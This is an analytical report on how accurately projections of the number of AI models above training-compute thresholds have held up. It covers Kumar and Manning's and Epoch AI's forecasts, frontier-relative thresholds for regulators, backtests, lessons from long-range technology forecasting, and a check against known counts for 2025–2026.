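Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that a wrong model by itself rarely causes a forecast to fail, because if nothing changes, its errors stay about the same size as before. The exception is a model that gets the trend wrong, which Clements and Hendry rank as the next most important cause of failure after location shifts. Choosing between an exponential and a straight line means choosing a trend, so it deserves more attention than, for example, refining how either curve is fitted.

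Their work also qualifies Epoch's statement that accuracy inherently decreases with distance. Error usually grows with the horizon, but when breaks are possible, a forecast for a distant year is not necessarily less certain than one for a near year. After the change in M1, forecasts made several quarters ahead were mostly more accurate than those made one quarter ahead, because the long-run growth rate had stayed the same and only the level had moved. Similarly, if a chip shortage delayed many model releases by a year and developers then caught up, a forecast of the model count for the year of the shortage would miss badly, while one for three years later could still be about right.

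### Do the published ranges get wider?

If counts are less certain further into the future, forecasters' published ranges should widen with the horizon. Whether they do depends on how one measures width. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for the cumulative number of models are below, with the ratio of each interval's upper bound to its lower bound.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Ratio | Above 10^26 FLOP | Ratio |
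|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32 to 64 | 2.0 | 3 to 11 | 3.7 |
| 2026 | 51 to 119 | 2.3 | 12 to 38 | 3.2 |
| 2027 | 76 to 201 | 2.6 | 27 to 81 | 3.0 |
| 2028 | 103 to 306 | 3.0 | 45 to 148 | 3.3 |

At 10^25 the ratio rises every year, as one would expect. Much of the 2025 count was models that already existed (Kumar and Manning counted 23 at the end of 2024), so there was less room for error. By 2028 most of the count is models that developers hadn't yet trained when the projection came out.

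At 10^26, the ratio of the high estimate to the low one falls until 2027 and then rises slightly, but it is still lower in 2028 than in 2025. At 10^27, it falls from 20 in 2027 (1 to 20 models) to about 6 in 2028 (9 to 56). In relative terms, these counts become more certain further into the future, at least for a while.

The gap between Epoch AI's aggressive and conservative scenarios for models above 10^26 FLOP grows from about 70 models at the start of 2027 to 467 at the start of 2030. The ratio between them changes little, with the aggressive count about eight times the conservative one in 2027 and almost nine times in 2030. Kumar and Manning's intervals also widen every year, from 8 models wide to 103 at 10^26 FLOP and from 32 to 203 at 10^25.

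The published ranges probably understate how fast the real error grows, because they leave out some sources of error that get worse with time. Kumar and Manning's intervals cover uncertainty about growth and about how developers divide their compute, but they use the same distribution for that division from 2025 to 2028. Epoch's scenarios include both linear and exponential trends. Neither projection allows for a break such as a war, and Epoch says it also ignores any effect of regulation on the number of models. Clements and Hendry make the same criticism of standard economic forecasts, whose intervals cover only the uncertainties that forecasters know how to calculate.

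### Why a threshold near the frontier is harder to forecast

A small example helps explain the falling ratios at 10^26 and 10^27. Kumar and Manning's median projection for 2027 has 8 new models within half an order of magnitude of the largest run, 16 within one order of magnitude and 24 within one and a half, which is 8 models in each half order of magnitude. Suppose this pattern continues further down and the largest run of the year is expected to use 10^28 FLOP. Now suppose every training run turns out smaller or larger than expected by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2.

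| Threshold (FLOP) | Expected new models | If runs are 3.2 times smaller | If runs are 3.2 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10^27 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 10^27 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 10^26 | 32 | 24 | 40 |
| 10^25 | 48 | 40 | 56 |

The error is 8 models at every threshold. That is only a sixth of the expected count at 10^25, but at the highest threshold it could mean either no models or twice as many as expected.

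The rule behind the table can be written as

yearly count = b × log10(L/T)

where L is the compute of the largest run, T is the threshold and b is the number of models per order of magnitude, here 16. The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of errors in compute. Take a threshold equal to today's largest run, and compare growth of 3 and 5 times a year. After five years the largest runs differ by a factor of 13, but the yearly counts are about 38 and 56, which differ only by a factor of 1.5. For a threshold a hundred times higher, the counts are about 6 and 24, a factor of four. In reality the pattern can't continue downwards forever, because developers release a limited number of models. That makes counts at low thresholds even less sensitive to compute.

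A fixed threshold falls further below the frontier as the frontier grows. For several years this can offset the growing error in the compute forecast, which is why the relative range at 10^26 barely changes.

Kumar and Manning's own tests also show that counts at higher thresholds are more sensitive to compute growth. They raised the weight on the historical growth rate of 6.3 times a year from 10% to 50%, which increased growth in total compute from about 3.7 to 4.9 times a year. The median count for the end of 2028 rose by 30% at 10^25 (from 150 to 195), by 58% at 10^26 (from 64 to 101) and by more than 170% at 10^27 (from 15 to 41). At 10^28 it rose from 0 to 8.

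Projections are even less reliable near the frontier, where counts are small. If a forecaster expects three models above a threshold, one cancelled project removes a third of them, and the decisions of two or three companies can matter more than any trend. Individual delays and surprises mostly cancel out when the expected count is closer to a hundred.

Other mistakes affect low thresholds at least as much as high ones. If developers release half as many models of every size as expected, the count halves at every threshold, and the largest absolute error is at the lowest one. An error in how concentrated compute is can even leave the counts at high thresholds almost unchanged. Kumar and Manning tried an alternative assumption, that the largest model typically takes a bigger share of the year's training compute. The median for 2028 fell from 165 to 137 at 10^25 and from 81 to 68 at 10^26,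 but only from 27 to 26 at 10^27. Near the frontier, the larger size of the models nearly makes up for their smaller number.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold keeps the ratio L/T constant. If it includes every model within one order of magnitude of the largest run, L/T is always 10, its logarithm is always 1, and the yearly count is b. Neither growth in compute nor an error in the growth rate then changes the count.

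Kumar and Manning's medians for such a threshold are therefore very stable, at 14 new models in 2025, 15 in 2026, 16 in 2027 and 15 in 2028. A narrower threshold of half an order of magnitude includes 6 to 8 models a year, and a wider one of one and a half orders includes 20 to 24. For a regulator that has to hire staff years in advance, a stable count looks much better than one that keeps rising.

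The 90% interval for models within one order of magnitude is wide, however. It runs from 7 to 35 in 2028, so the upper bound is 5 times the lower, compared with 3.3 times for the cumulative count above 10^26. Most of this uncertainty comes from the share of the year's training compute that goes into the largest model. Kumar and Manning let that share vary between 5% and 50%, which changes the number of models near the frontier by a factor of ten, as in the earlier example with 100 units of compute. The range is reasonable, given that GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the compute in their data for 2020 and Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, for only 15%. The actual number of models within one order of magnitude was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

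The median is stable partly because the projection draws the largest model's share from the same distribution every year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI instead lets the number of near-frontier models differ between scenarios, and by 2030 its highest count is almost 19 times its lowest, about twice the relative spread of the count above 10^26. Although a frontier-relative threshold protects a regulator from mistakes about growth, the regulator is still fully exposed to mistakes about how many developers can keep up with the leader.

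Applying a rule of this kind also requires knowing the size of the largest run. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If some company had secretly trained a model with ten times as much compute, the threshold should be 5 × 10^26, and Grok 4 would only just reach it. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because, as Costa found, estimates are missing for so many closed systems. A regulator would probably have to require developers to report their figures.

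Kumar and Manning sketch how the rule could work. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would note the largest existing model. Any model trained during the period would be subject to extra reporting if it was larger than that model or within one order of magnitude of it. Developers would then know the threshold before they started a short run, but not before a run that lasts longer than the period.

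Such a rule makes sense if a model is risky because it can do things that no earlier model could. But if the risk comes from what a certain amount of compute makes possible, a threshold that moves with the frontier will stop covering some dangerous models. At Epoch's growth rate, a new model as large as today's largest would fall below the threshold after about eighteen months. It might also be more capable than today's, since better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Epoch reports that estimates of this improvement range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year.

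### Planning for a fixed threshold

For a regulator with a fixed threshold, the absolute error matters most, because each additional model is additional work. If the European Commission planned for Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and the count reached the top of the interval, it would have 141 more models to deal with than expected. The workload would also grow faster each year, since the count in the 95th-percentile projection rises by 37 models in 2025, 55 in 2026, 82 in 2027 and 105 in 2028.

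Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could respond by expanding their capacity and lightening the requirements for less risky models, or by excluding some models from the rules. Raising the threshold is the simplest way to exclude models. At the end of 2028, the interval is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 9 to 56 above 10^27. The count above the higher threshold is less certain in relative terms, but its interval is only 47 models wide instead of 203, so a regulator would find it easier to prepare for.

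The benefit fades as the frontier advances, so a government that raises its threshold once will have to raise it again. If it reviews the threshold every two years, it only needs to project the count two years ahead, when the difference between threefold and fivefold annual growth in compute is a factor of 2.8, compared with 13 after five years. Each review can also start from the latest data, which removes much of the error caused by any break in the trend that has already happened.

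*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that compute thresholds may need very frequent updating because algorithms improve so quickly. It recommends that governments use them, if at all, as a simple first filter to find developers who may need closer scrutiny. Forecast errors would then matter less. A regulator can cope with twice as many models as expected if a quick check is enough to dismiss most of them, but would have much more difficulty if every model above the threshold required a full evaluation.

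## How accurate have such projections been when tested?

It is too early to check projections for 2028 or 2030, but researchers can backtest a projection method by fitting it to data up to an earlier date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Epoch AI ran a small backtest in 2025, and Kumar and Manning compared their model's results with past counts. Both methods did fairly well, but neither test looked more than five years ahead. The evidence for longer horizons comes from forecasts of other things, mostly other technologies.

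### A test at two and five years

Epoch AI tested its method by predicting how many models released in 2024 would exceed each of four compute thresholds. Predictions based on data up to 2022, two years before the target, missed by 5 models on average. With data only up to 2019, five years before the target, the average miss was 8.5 models.

Whether that error is large depends on how many models there were to predict. In Kumar and Manning's data, no model had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2022, and 4 had by the end of 2023. Epoch counted 24 by the end of 2024, so about 20 came out that year. An error of 8.5 models is more than 40% of that number. Extrapolating the trend was still much more accurate than assuming no change, which in 2022 would have meant predicting no such models and missing all 20.

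The five-year error was 1.7 times the two-year error, close to what the τ + τ²/m rule for random shocks predicts. If the data start in 2010, the first run used 12 yearly changes to project 2 years ahead, so the rule gives 2 + 4/12, or 2.33. The second used 9 yearly changes to project 5 years ahead, giving 5 + 25/9, or 7.78. These are squared errors, so the typical errors should differ by a factor of the square root of 7.78/2.33, or about 1.8. The rule applies to the logarithm of compute, but yearly counts rise roughly in proportion to that logarithm, so the ratio should be about the same for counts.

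This agreement is encouraging but can't confirm the rule, because there are only two data points, both from 2024. If that was an unusual year for AI, it distorted both results. Any surprises in 2023 and 2024 also affected both forecasts. Using four thresholds adds little independent evidence, because every model above 10^25 FLOP is also above 10^24. The ratio is also sensitive to a difference of one model. It would have been 2.1 if the two-year forecast had missed by 4 models instead of 5, and 1.4 if it had missed by 6.

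Epoch's backtest also used a simpler method than its projections do. It extended the average trend in training compute directly, whereas the projections estimate the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then reconstruct the distribution of models below it. The result therefore supports extrapolating compute in general, but it can't show whether Epoch's investment figures are right or whether its three scenarios cover a sensible range.

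The data for 2024 were incomplete too, because of the reporting lag. Any missing models would make a prediction that was too high look worse than it was, and one that was too low look better. Hindsight is a subtler problem. Epoch split its existing database by date, so the first run could use models from 2021 and 2022 that may have been added only later. A forecaster at the end of 2022 would have had less complete data for those years. Epoch's researchers also already knew that compute had kept growing when they chose to extrapolate it.

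### What the test implies for 2030 and beyond

The backtest's yearly errors give a rough estimate of the error in the cumulative projection of over 200 models by 2030. If each year's miss grows with the horizon as the rule predicts, reaches 8.5 models in the fifth year and always goes in the same direction, the misses add up to about 30 models over five years. But Epoch expects about twice as many notable models a year in 2025–2029 as in 2023, and the misses will probably grow with the number of models. Scaling them up in proportion gives a total of about 65, a little over a quarter of the median projection of 235.

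Epoch's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models, which leaves room for much larger errors than this. Such a wide range seems wise because the backtest covers so little.

Epoch didn't test projections beyond five years, and a longer test would be hard to run. With data from 2010 to 2024, a ten-year test would have to stop at 2014 and estimate growth from only four yearly changes. By the same rule, its typical error would be about twice that of the five-year test, and much of the difference would come from having so little data. A forecaster who starts in 2024 has 14 yearly changes, so the rule implies a typical error at ten years only about 1.6 times the error at five, measured in logarithms. If the typical error in the largest run's compute were a factor of 3 at five years, it would be a factor of almost 6 at ten. Accuracy would therefore decline gradually after five years if random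 shocks were the only problem, but the rule doesn't allow for a break in the trend.

Epoch argues that the larger five-year error is unsurprising, since 2019 was before large language models such as GPT-3. It is somewhat reassured that the method still gave roughly the right answer despite such a big change in the field. The point is fair but limited, because the compute of the largest runs kept growing at a similar rate between 2019 and 2024, even as developers changed what they trained. The test therefore shows that the method can work when developers change the kind of model they build, but not how accurate it would be if growth in compute slowed sharply.

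### A check against known counts

Kumar and Manning ran their model for 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with 24 known counts. Half were cumulative counts of AI models above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and half were yearly counts of AI models within 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude of the largest run. All 24 fell within the model's 90% intervals. Kumar and Manning call this "considerable evidence" that their intervals for future years will also contain the true numbers.

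This test is weaker evidence than it sounds because the model was fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes all four of the years tested. The check was still worth doing, since a failure to reproduce that data would have revealed a problem with the model. But it doesn't show how well the model predicts years it hasn't been fitted to. Testing that would have meant fitting the model to data up to 2019, for example, and then predicting 2023. That would have been a very demanding test, with only three years of data to learn from.

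Four of the 24 counts were also too easy to be informative. No AI model exceeded 10^24 FLOP in 2020, and none exceeded 10^25 in 2020, 2021 or 2022. The forecasting model's interval for each of these counts ran from zero to zero. The other 20 counts aren't independent, since a cumulative count for 2023 includes every model from 2022.

If the counts had been independent and the intervals well calibrated, about two of the 24 should have fallen outside, and the chance of all 24 falling inside would have been only about 8%. That all 24 did could mean the intervals are slightly too wide, but the counts overlap so much that this isn't strong evidence.

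The medians are more revealing than the intervals. They were very accurate at the fixed thresholds. For models above 10^23 FLOP, the median was exactly right in both 2022 (29 models) and 2023 (54 models), and the largest miss at any fixed threshold was 4 models. The medians were much less accurate near the frontier. The table compares the actual number of new models within one order of magnitude of the largest run with the number from Kumar and Manning's model.

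| Year | Actual | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 12 | 5 to 24 |
| 2021 | 19 | 9 | 5 to 34 |
| 2022 | 16 | 9 | 4 to 28 |
| 2023 | 11 | 9 | 5 to 35 |

The median projection was off by 6 models on average, when the actual number averaged only 13. From 2020 to 2021, the actual number almost tripled while the median projection fell. The forecasting model uses the same assumptions every year, so it can't predict such swings. Its steady projection of 14 to 16 models a year for 2025–2028 is best read as a guess at a typical year.

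Kumar and Manning also changed an assumption between the check and the projection. For 2020–2023, they assumed that the largest training run used between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, with every value equally likely and a median of about 28%. For 2025–2028, they favoured smaller shares, with a median of about 16%, because they expected more developers to train models at the largest scale. That expectation is reasonable, but the check on past years did not test it.

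The model was tested against one year outside the fitted data. For the end of 2024, the projection was 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, with an interval of 18 to 27, and Epoch had counted 24. This is impressive, since only 4 such models existed a year earlier, but Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest 2024 model to that of GPT-4o, which they already knew. Otherwise this figure would have had to be estimated, and it is one of the hardest inputs to predict.

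### How well have trends in other technologies held up?

The history of AI model counts is too short to test forecasts over ten or twenty years, but some other technologies have much longer records. Farmer and Lafond tested their random-walk method on the cost records of 53 technologies. They forecast a technology's later costs from six consecutive years of data, then moved forward a year and repeated this as often as the data allowed. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to twenty years ahead, with the actual costs.

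The errors grew with the horizon almost as the rule predicts. Squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce, but once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, a single formula matched the errors at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty. The forecasts did not suddenly stop working at five years or at any other horizon, so the results give no reason to treat five years as a special limit.

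Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test properly. This supports using the whole record of training compute rather than just the last few years. They also found that progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This could have been chance up to eleven years ahead, and beyond that they had far fewer forecasts to judge by. If training compute behaved the same way, long projections of model counts would tend to be a little too high.

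Compute may be harder to forecast than these costs. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster at the start of the record couldn't have known which trends would last, so leaving out the failures may make extrapolation look better than it was. But they report that their basic results don't depend much on which technologies they include.

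Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are more erratic. In their data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Training compute at the frontier has grown about twice as fast. The two curves they fitted to this relationship, if extended to that rate, imply that a typical yearly shock would change compute by a factor of 2 or 3. With 14 years of data and a yearly shock of a factor of 2, a five-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 6.

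This estimate is speculative because it extrapolates far beyond the data and because much of the growth in compute comes from spending rather than better technology. The fairly steady growth of the past 15 years suggests the real shocks are smaller. Even so, it would be unwise to assume training compute is as predictable as the price of a chemical.

### How old technology forecasts turned out

Another way to judge long-range forecasting is to check how many old predictions came true. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine factors that might affect a forecast's accuracy, such as the method and the kind of source. Only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they had shorter horizons or used quantitative methods.

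A forecast counted as a success if the gap between the predicted year and the year the event happened was at most 30% of the forecast's horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Under this rule, Epoch's May 2025 projection of 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 would succeed if the 200th model came out between late summer 2028 and spring 2031.

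*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38 to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of one to five years and six to ten years, but only 14% succeeded at eleven years or more. The longest forecasts did worse even though the rule allows more time for distant events. Accuracy was about the same on both sides of the five-year mark and fell only after ten years. If model counts behave like the technologies in this sample, a projection for six or seven years ahead shouldn't be much worse than one for five.

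But a later study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. It extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports with horizons of ten years or more. The reports covered subjects from energy to population and included work by the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Outcomes could be established for 435 of the forecasts, and the study analysed 423 using the same 30% rule.

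This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. Every forecast in the second study looked at least ten years ahead, so the drop that Fye and colleagues found could have happened before then. The second study also included subjects that change slowly, such as population. Its results leave out more than 40% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess, because the researchers ran out of time or couldn't find reliable information. This could have skewed the sample, since forecasts that are easy to check may also be easier to get right.

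Mullins found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, which is encouraging for projections of model counts. Fye and colleagues had earlier found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Projections of model counts are mainly about timing. Hardly anyone doubts that there will eventually be 200 models above 10^26 FLOP, but a regulator needs to know whether that will be in 2029 or 2034.

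### When long forecasts did better than expected

Some long-range forecasts have been surprisingly accurate. Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about which military technologies would exist by 2020. The sources ranged from a formal report to a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76, far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for horizons of more than ten years.

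Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. A prediction counted as true if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it was only a tested prototype or had arrived fifteen years early. The scientists could also give partial credit, and Kott and Perconti had removed vague predictions and ignored any caveats in the rest. They didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they describe as a profound limitation. A forecast of how many models will pass a threshold in a given year can't be scored this leniently.

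The differences between kinds of technology are more useful, since the same people scored them all in the same way. Predictions about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found the same pattern in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, even though the forecasts covered 33 years.

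Albright's explanation, which Kott and Perconti quote, is that the costs of computing and communication were already falling steadily in 1967 and their capabilities were rising, so forecasters could see these trends and extend them. Training compute offers a similar advantage because it has followed a steady trend since 2010. But Kahn and Wiener only had to predict which things would become possible as computers improved. Predicting how many computers of a certain size would exist in 2000 would have been much harder.

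Two smaller results also suggest that long forecasts are possible. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which forecasters said that nine developments would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, and someone guessing at random would do that well only about 5% of the time. Kott and Perconti also cite a forecasting project called TechCast, whose ten-year predictions of when technologies would become widely used were off by one to three years on average. The samples are small or self-selected, but they provide some evidence that some things can be predicted ten years ahead.

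### How much can these records tell us?

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed this research for a grantmaking organisation and found it "difficult to learn much of value" from past long-range forecasts. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 prediction of a central data storage facility "with wide access" could have come true in any of several decades, depending on how many people count as wide access. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. There was usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so a high success rate could just mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins' study himself but warns against drawing major conclusions from it.

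Projections of model counts avoid some of these problems. They give definite numbers, dates and ranges, and anyone can compare them with a simple extension of the last few years. However, they are more vulnerable than most forecasts to changes in measurement. Muehlhauser notes that something people measure reliably when a forecast is made may no longer be measured reliably when the forecast comes due. This is already happening with training compute, as developers publish fewer details and Epoch changes the criteria for its database. By 2030, it may be hard to agree on the true count, and therefore on whether a forecast was right.

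Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work avoids most of the problems with older studies. Tetlock asked experts to forecast political and economic events one to 25 years ahead, and gave them clear options so he could compare their answers with random guessing. His results are the source of a popular claim that expert predictions are little better than chance after five years. But the "long-term" forecasts in those results, published in 2005, mostly looked three to five years ahead, because very few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Muehlhauser also found that the difference between the short-term and long-term scores was smaller than he had expected.

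Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project had much shorter horizons, mostly one to six months. Muehlhauser reproduces an unpublished chart from the project showing that ordinary participants did no better than chance about a year before a question closed. The best participants, called superforecasters, did much better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser says this is at least compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly at longer horizons, but a single year is too short to tell whether it does.

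Most of these questions were very different from projecting model counts. Which party will win the election after next depends on close contests, with little trend to extend, whereas the number of large AI models depends on spending and construction that build up over years. Projections of model counts will therefore probably lose accuracy more slowly than political forecasts did, at least while the trend in compute continues.

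### The 2018 trend in training compute

One well-known trend in AI compute did not continue. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing about 11.5 times a year. Epoch's figure, based on a longer period, is 4.6 times a year, or a doubling every five and a half months.

Over five years, OpenAI's trend of 11.5 times a year multiplies compute by about 200,000, while Epoch's rate of 4.6 times a year multiplies it by about 2,000. If compute had grown at Epoch's rate, a five-year projection from OpenAI's trend would have overestimated the compute used in the largest run by a factor of about 100.

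More recent models fit the slower rate well. Kumar and Manning list Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest model of 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 came out about 19 months later and used roughly ten times as much compute. Compute would have grown 11-fold over that period at Epoch's rate and 48-fold at OpenAI's.

There was good reason to doubt that the faster growth could last, because it would soon have become unaffordable. At Epoch's rates, better chips and longer training runs together multiply compute by only about 1.5 a year, so spending would have to grow almost eightfold every year to supply the rest. A developer with a $3 billion cluster at the beginning of 2025 would need one costing about $1.5 trillion by the beginning of 2028. Even Epoch's aggressive scenario reaches only $1 trillion by 2030.

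Random shocks can't easily explain a 100-fold error. With six years of data and typical yearly shocks of a factor of 1.5, the rule gives a typical five-year error of a factor of about 3.4. The growth rate was wrong for the years that followed. This may be partly because growth slowed and partly because a trend through a few record-breaking models over six years depends heavily on which models come first and last. Epoch's trend includes the same years but is much slower, which suggests that the choice of models and dates mattered.

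The error would have been smaller for a count of models than for compute, but still serious. Kumar and Manning found 7 to 19 models a year within one order of magnitude of the frontier. If the next order of magnitude down held as many, a 100-fold error would add roughly 14 to 38 models to the projected count for a single year. By comparison, Epoch's average error in its five-year backtest was 8.5 models.

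## What has happened since the projections were published in 2025?

It is now a few weeks before the end of 2026, so the projections for the end of 2025 can be compared with known counts. The known count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is within Kumar and Manning's interval. The count above 10^26 FLOP is at the bottom of their interval and well below Epoch AI's figure. However, these counts include only models whose training compute outsiders could estimate, and they could do so for very few of the largest models released since mid-2025.

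### Models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025

The best public count is Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch searched recent releases from seven companies with enough chips to train at that scale, the top models on benchmark leaderboards, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The list has 33 models in a copy from November 2026. Epoch believes another 22 are below the threshold but can't confidently rule them out.

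However, the list is out of date and gives a count for around the middle of 2025. Its newest language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out in May 2025, and it still describes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as in training.

As a mid-2025 count, it fits Kumar and Manning's projection very well. Their median rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, so at a steady pace it would have reached about 32 by the end of May. Developers didn't need to announce models any faster than in 2024 to match that pace. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), they announced roughly two models a month above this threshold in 2024, which is slightly more than Kumar and Manning's projected rate of 22 new models for 2025.

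The best evidence for the second half of 2025 is a table of benchmarked models that Epoch AI published with a comparison of open and closed models. The table covers releases up to May 2026 and gives training compute where Epoch has an estimate. It adds three models to the list: xAI's Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. That brings the total to 36 known models at the end of 2025, compared with a median projection of 45 and an interval of 32 to 64.

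The true number is probably higher, because the table has no compute figure for several prominent models from late 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. If each of these five had its own first training run above 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 41. If all 22 models that Epoch can't rule out were also above the threshold, the total would be 63, still just inside the interval.

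The count could also be slightly lower than 36. Six of the models on Epoch's list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small error could put any of them below the threshold. One is Inflection-2.5, whose developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch assumes at least 10^25 because a weaker model from the same developer used that much.

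The list may also count some models twice. It includes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which Epoch thinks were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If the base was GPT-4o, neither should count separately under Epoch's rule. Behemoth also shouldn't count unless Meta releases it, because Kumar and Manning project only released models.

Even so, the projection for 10^25 looks fine for 2025, though it was fairly easy to get right. About 30 such models already existed when Kumar and Manning published in April, six of them from the previous two months, so two more in the next eight months would be enough to bring the count to the bottom of the interval.

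### Models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025

The projections for 10^26 FLOP were a harder test, because only one or two such models existed in spring 2025. Kumar and Manning expected 7 by the end of the year, with an interval of 3 to 11, and Epoch AI expected about 10.

Three models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch's newer table: Grok-3 (3.5 × 10^26), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10^26) and Grok 4 (5.0 × 10^26). Claude Opus 4 may be a fourth. The older list puts it at 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but the newer table gives no figure. Grok 4 would count together with Grok-3 if xAI had made it by post-training the earlier model. However, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes Grok 4 as having been pretrained on more data than any previous model, which suggests a separate pretraining run.

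So the known count is 3 or 4. That is at the low end of Kumar and Manning's interval and less than half of Epoch's figure. Models without estimates could make up the difference, but some flagship models may not exceed 10^26. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship at release, and Epoch thinks it used much less compute than GPT-4.5.

In Costa's audit, only 8 of 27 closed systems, or about 30%, had a compute estimate. If the same were true of models above 10^26, three known models would imply about ten in total, which matches Epoch's figure. This calculation is much too rough to confirm the projection, since Costa audited a different set of systems, but it does show that the true count could be ten even though only three models are known. Given the example of GPT-5, it seems more likely that Epoch's figure was somewhat too high and that Kumar and Manning's was closer.

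### The end of 2026

The figures for the end of 2026 will be harder to check because there has been no full count since mid-2025. None appears among the autumn 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* list or on its *Data Insights* page. DataHub, which hosts public datasets, describes a March 2026 copy of Epoch's database that has one field for models estimated to exceed 10^25 FLOP and another for models that might. Epoch could therefore update its list of models fairly easily, but it would still lack estimates for the models that matter most.

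Epoch's table of benchmarked models has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 or Meta's Muse Spark, all released between February and April 2026. Two models from early 2026 with figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24 FLOP) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24 FLOP), are both below 10^25 FLOP. The known count is therefore the same for the end of 2026 as for the end of 2025.

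| Date and threshold | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI | Known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | no figure | 36 |
| End of 2025, 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | about 10 | 3 or 4 |
| End of 2026, 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | no figure | 36 |
| End of 2026, 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 | 3 or 4 |
| End of 2026, 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0 to 5) | about 10 | 0 |

Epoch's figure for 10^27 FLOP follows from its statement that the count at that threshold runs about a year behind the count at 10^26.

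The known counts for 2026 are far below the projections, but they are weak evidence of the true counts. Developers almost certainly released some models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to pass that threshold. Outsiders can't set a useful upper limit either, because they often can't tell which releases are new models in Epoch's sense. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. These would count as four models if each had its own initial training run, but as one if they all share a base.

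The size of the largest run is just as unclear. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, fourteen months after its release. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth slowed or some company has trained a much larger model without revealing enough for an estimate. Rapid growth in chips and spending makes the second explanation easy to believe, but a company with more chips doesn't always use them for a bigger run, as GPT-5 showed.

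### Fewer notable models

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also tracks how many notable models come out each year, using Epoch's database. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, counts 119 notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025.

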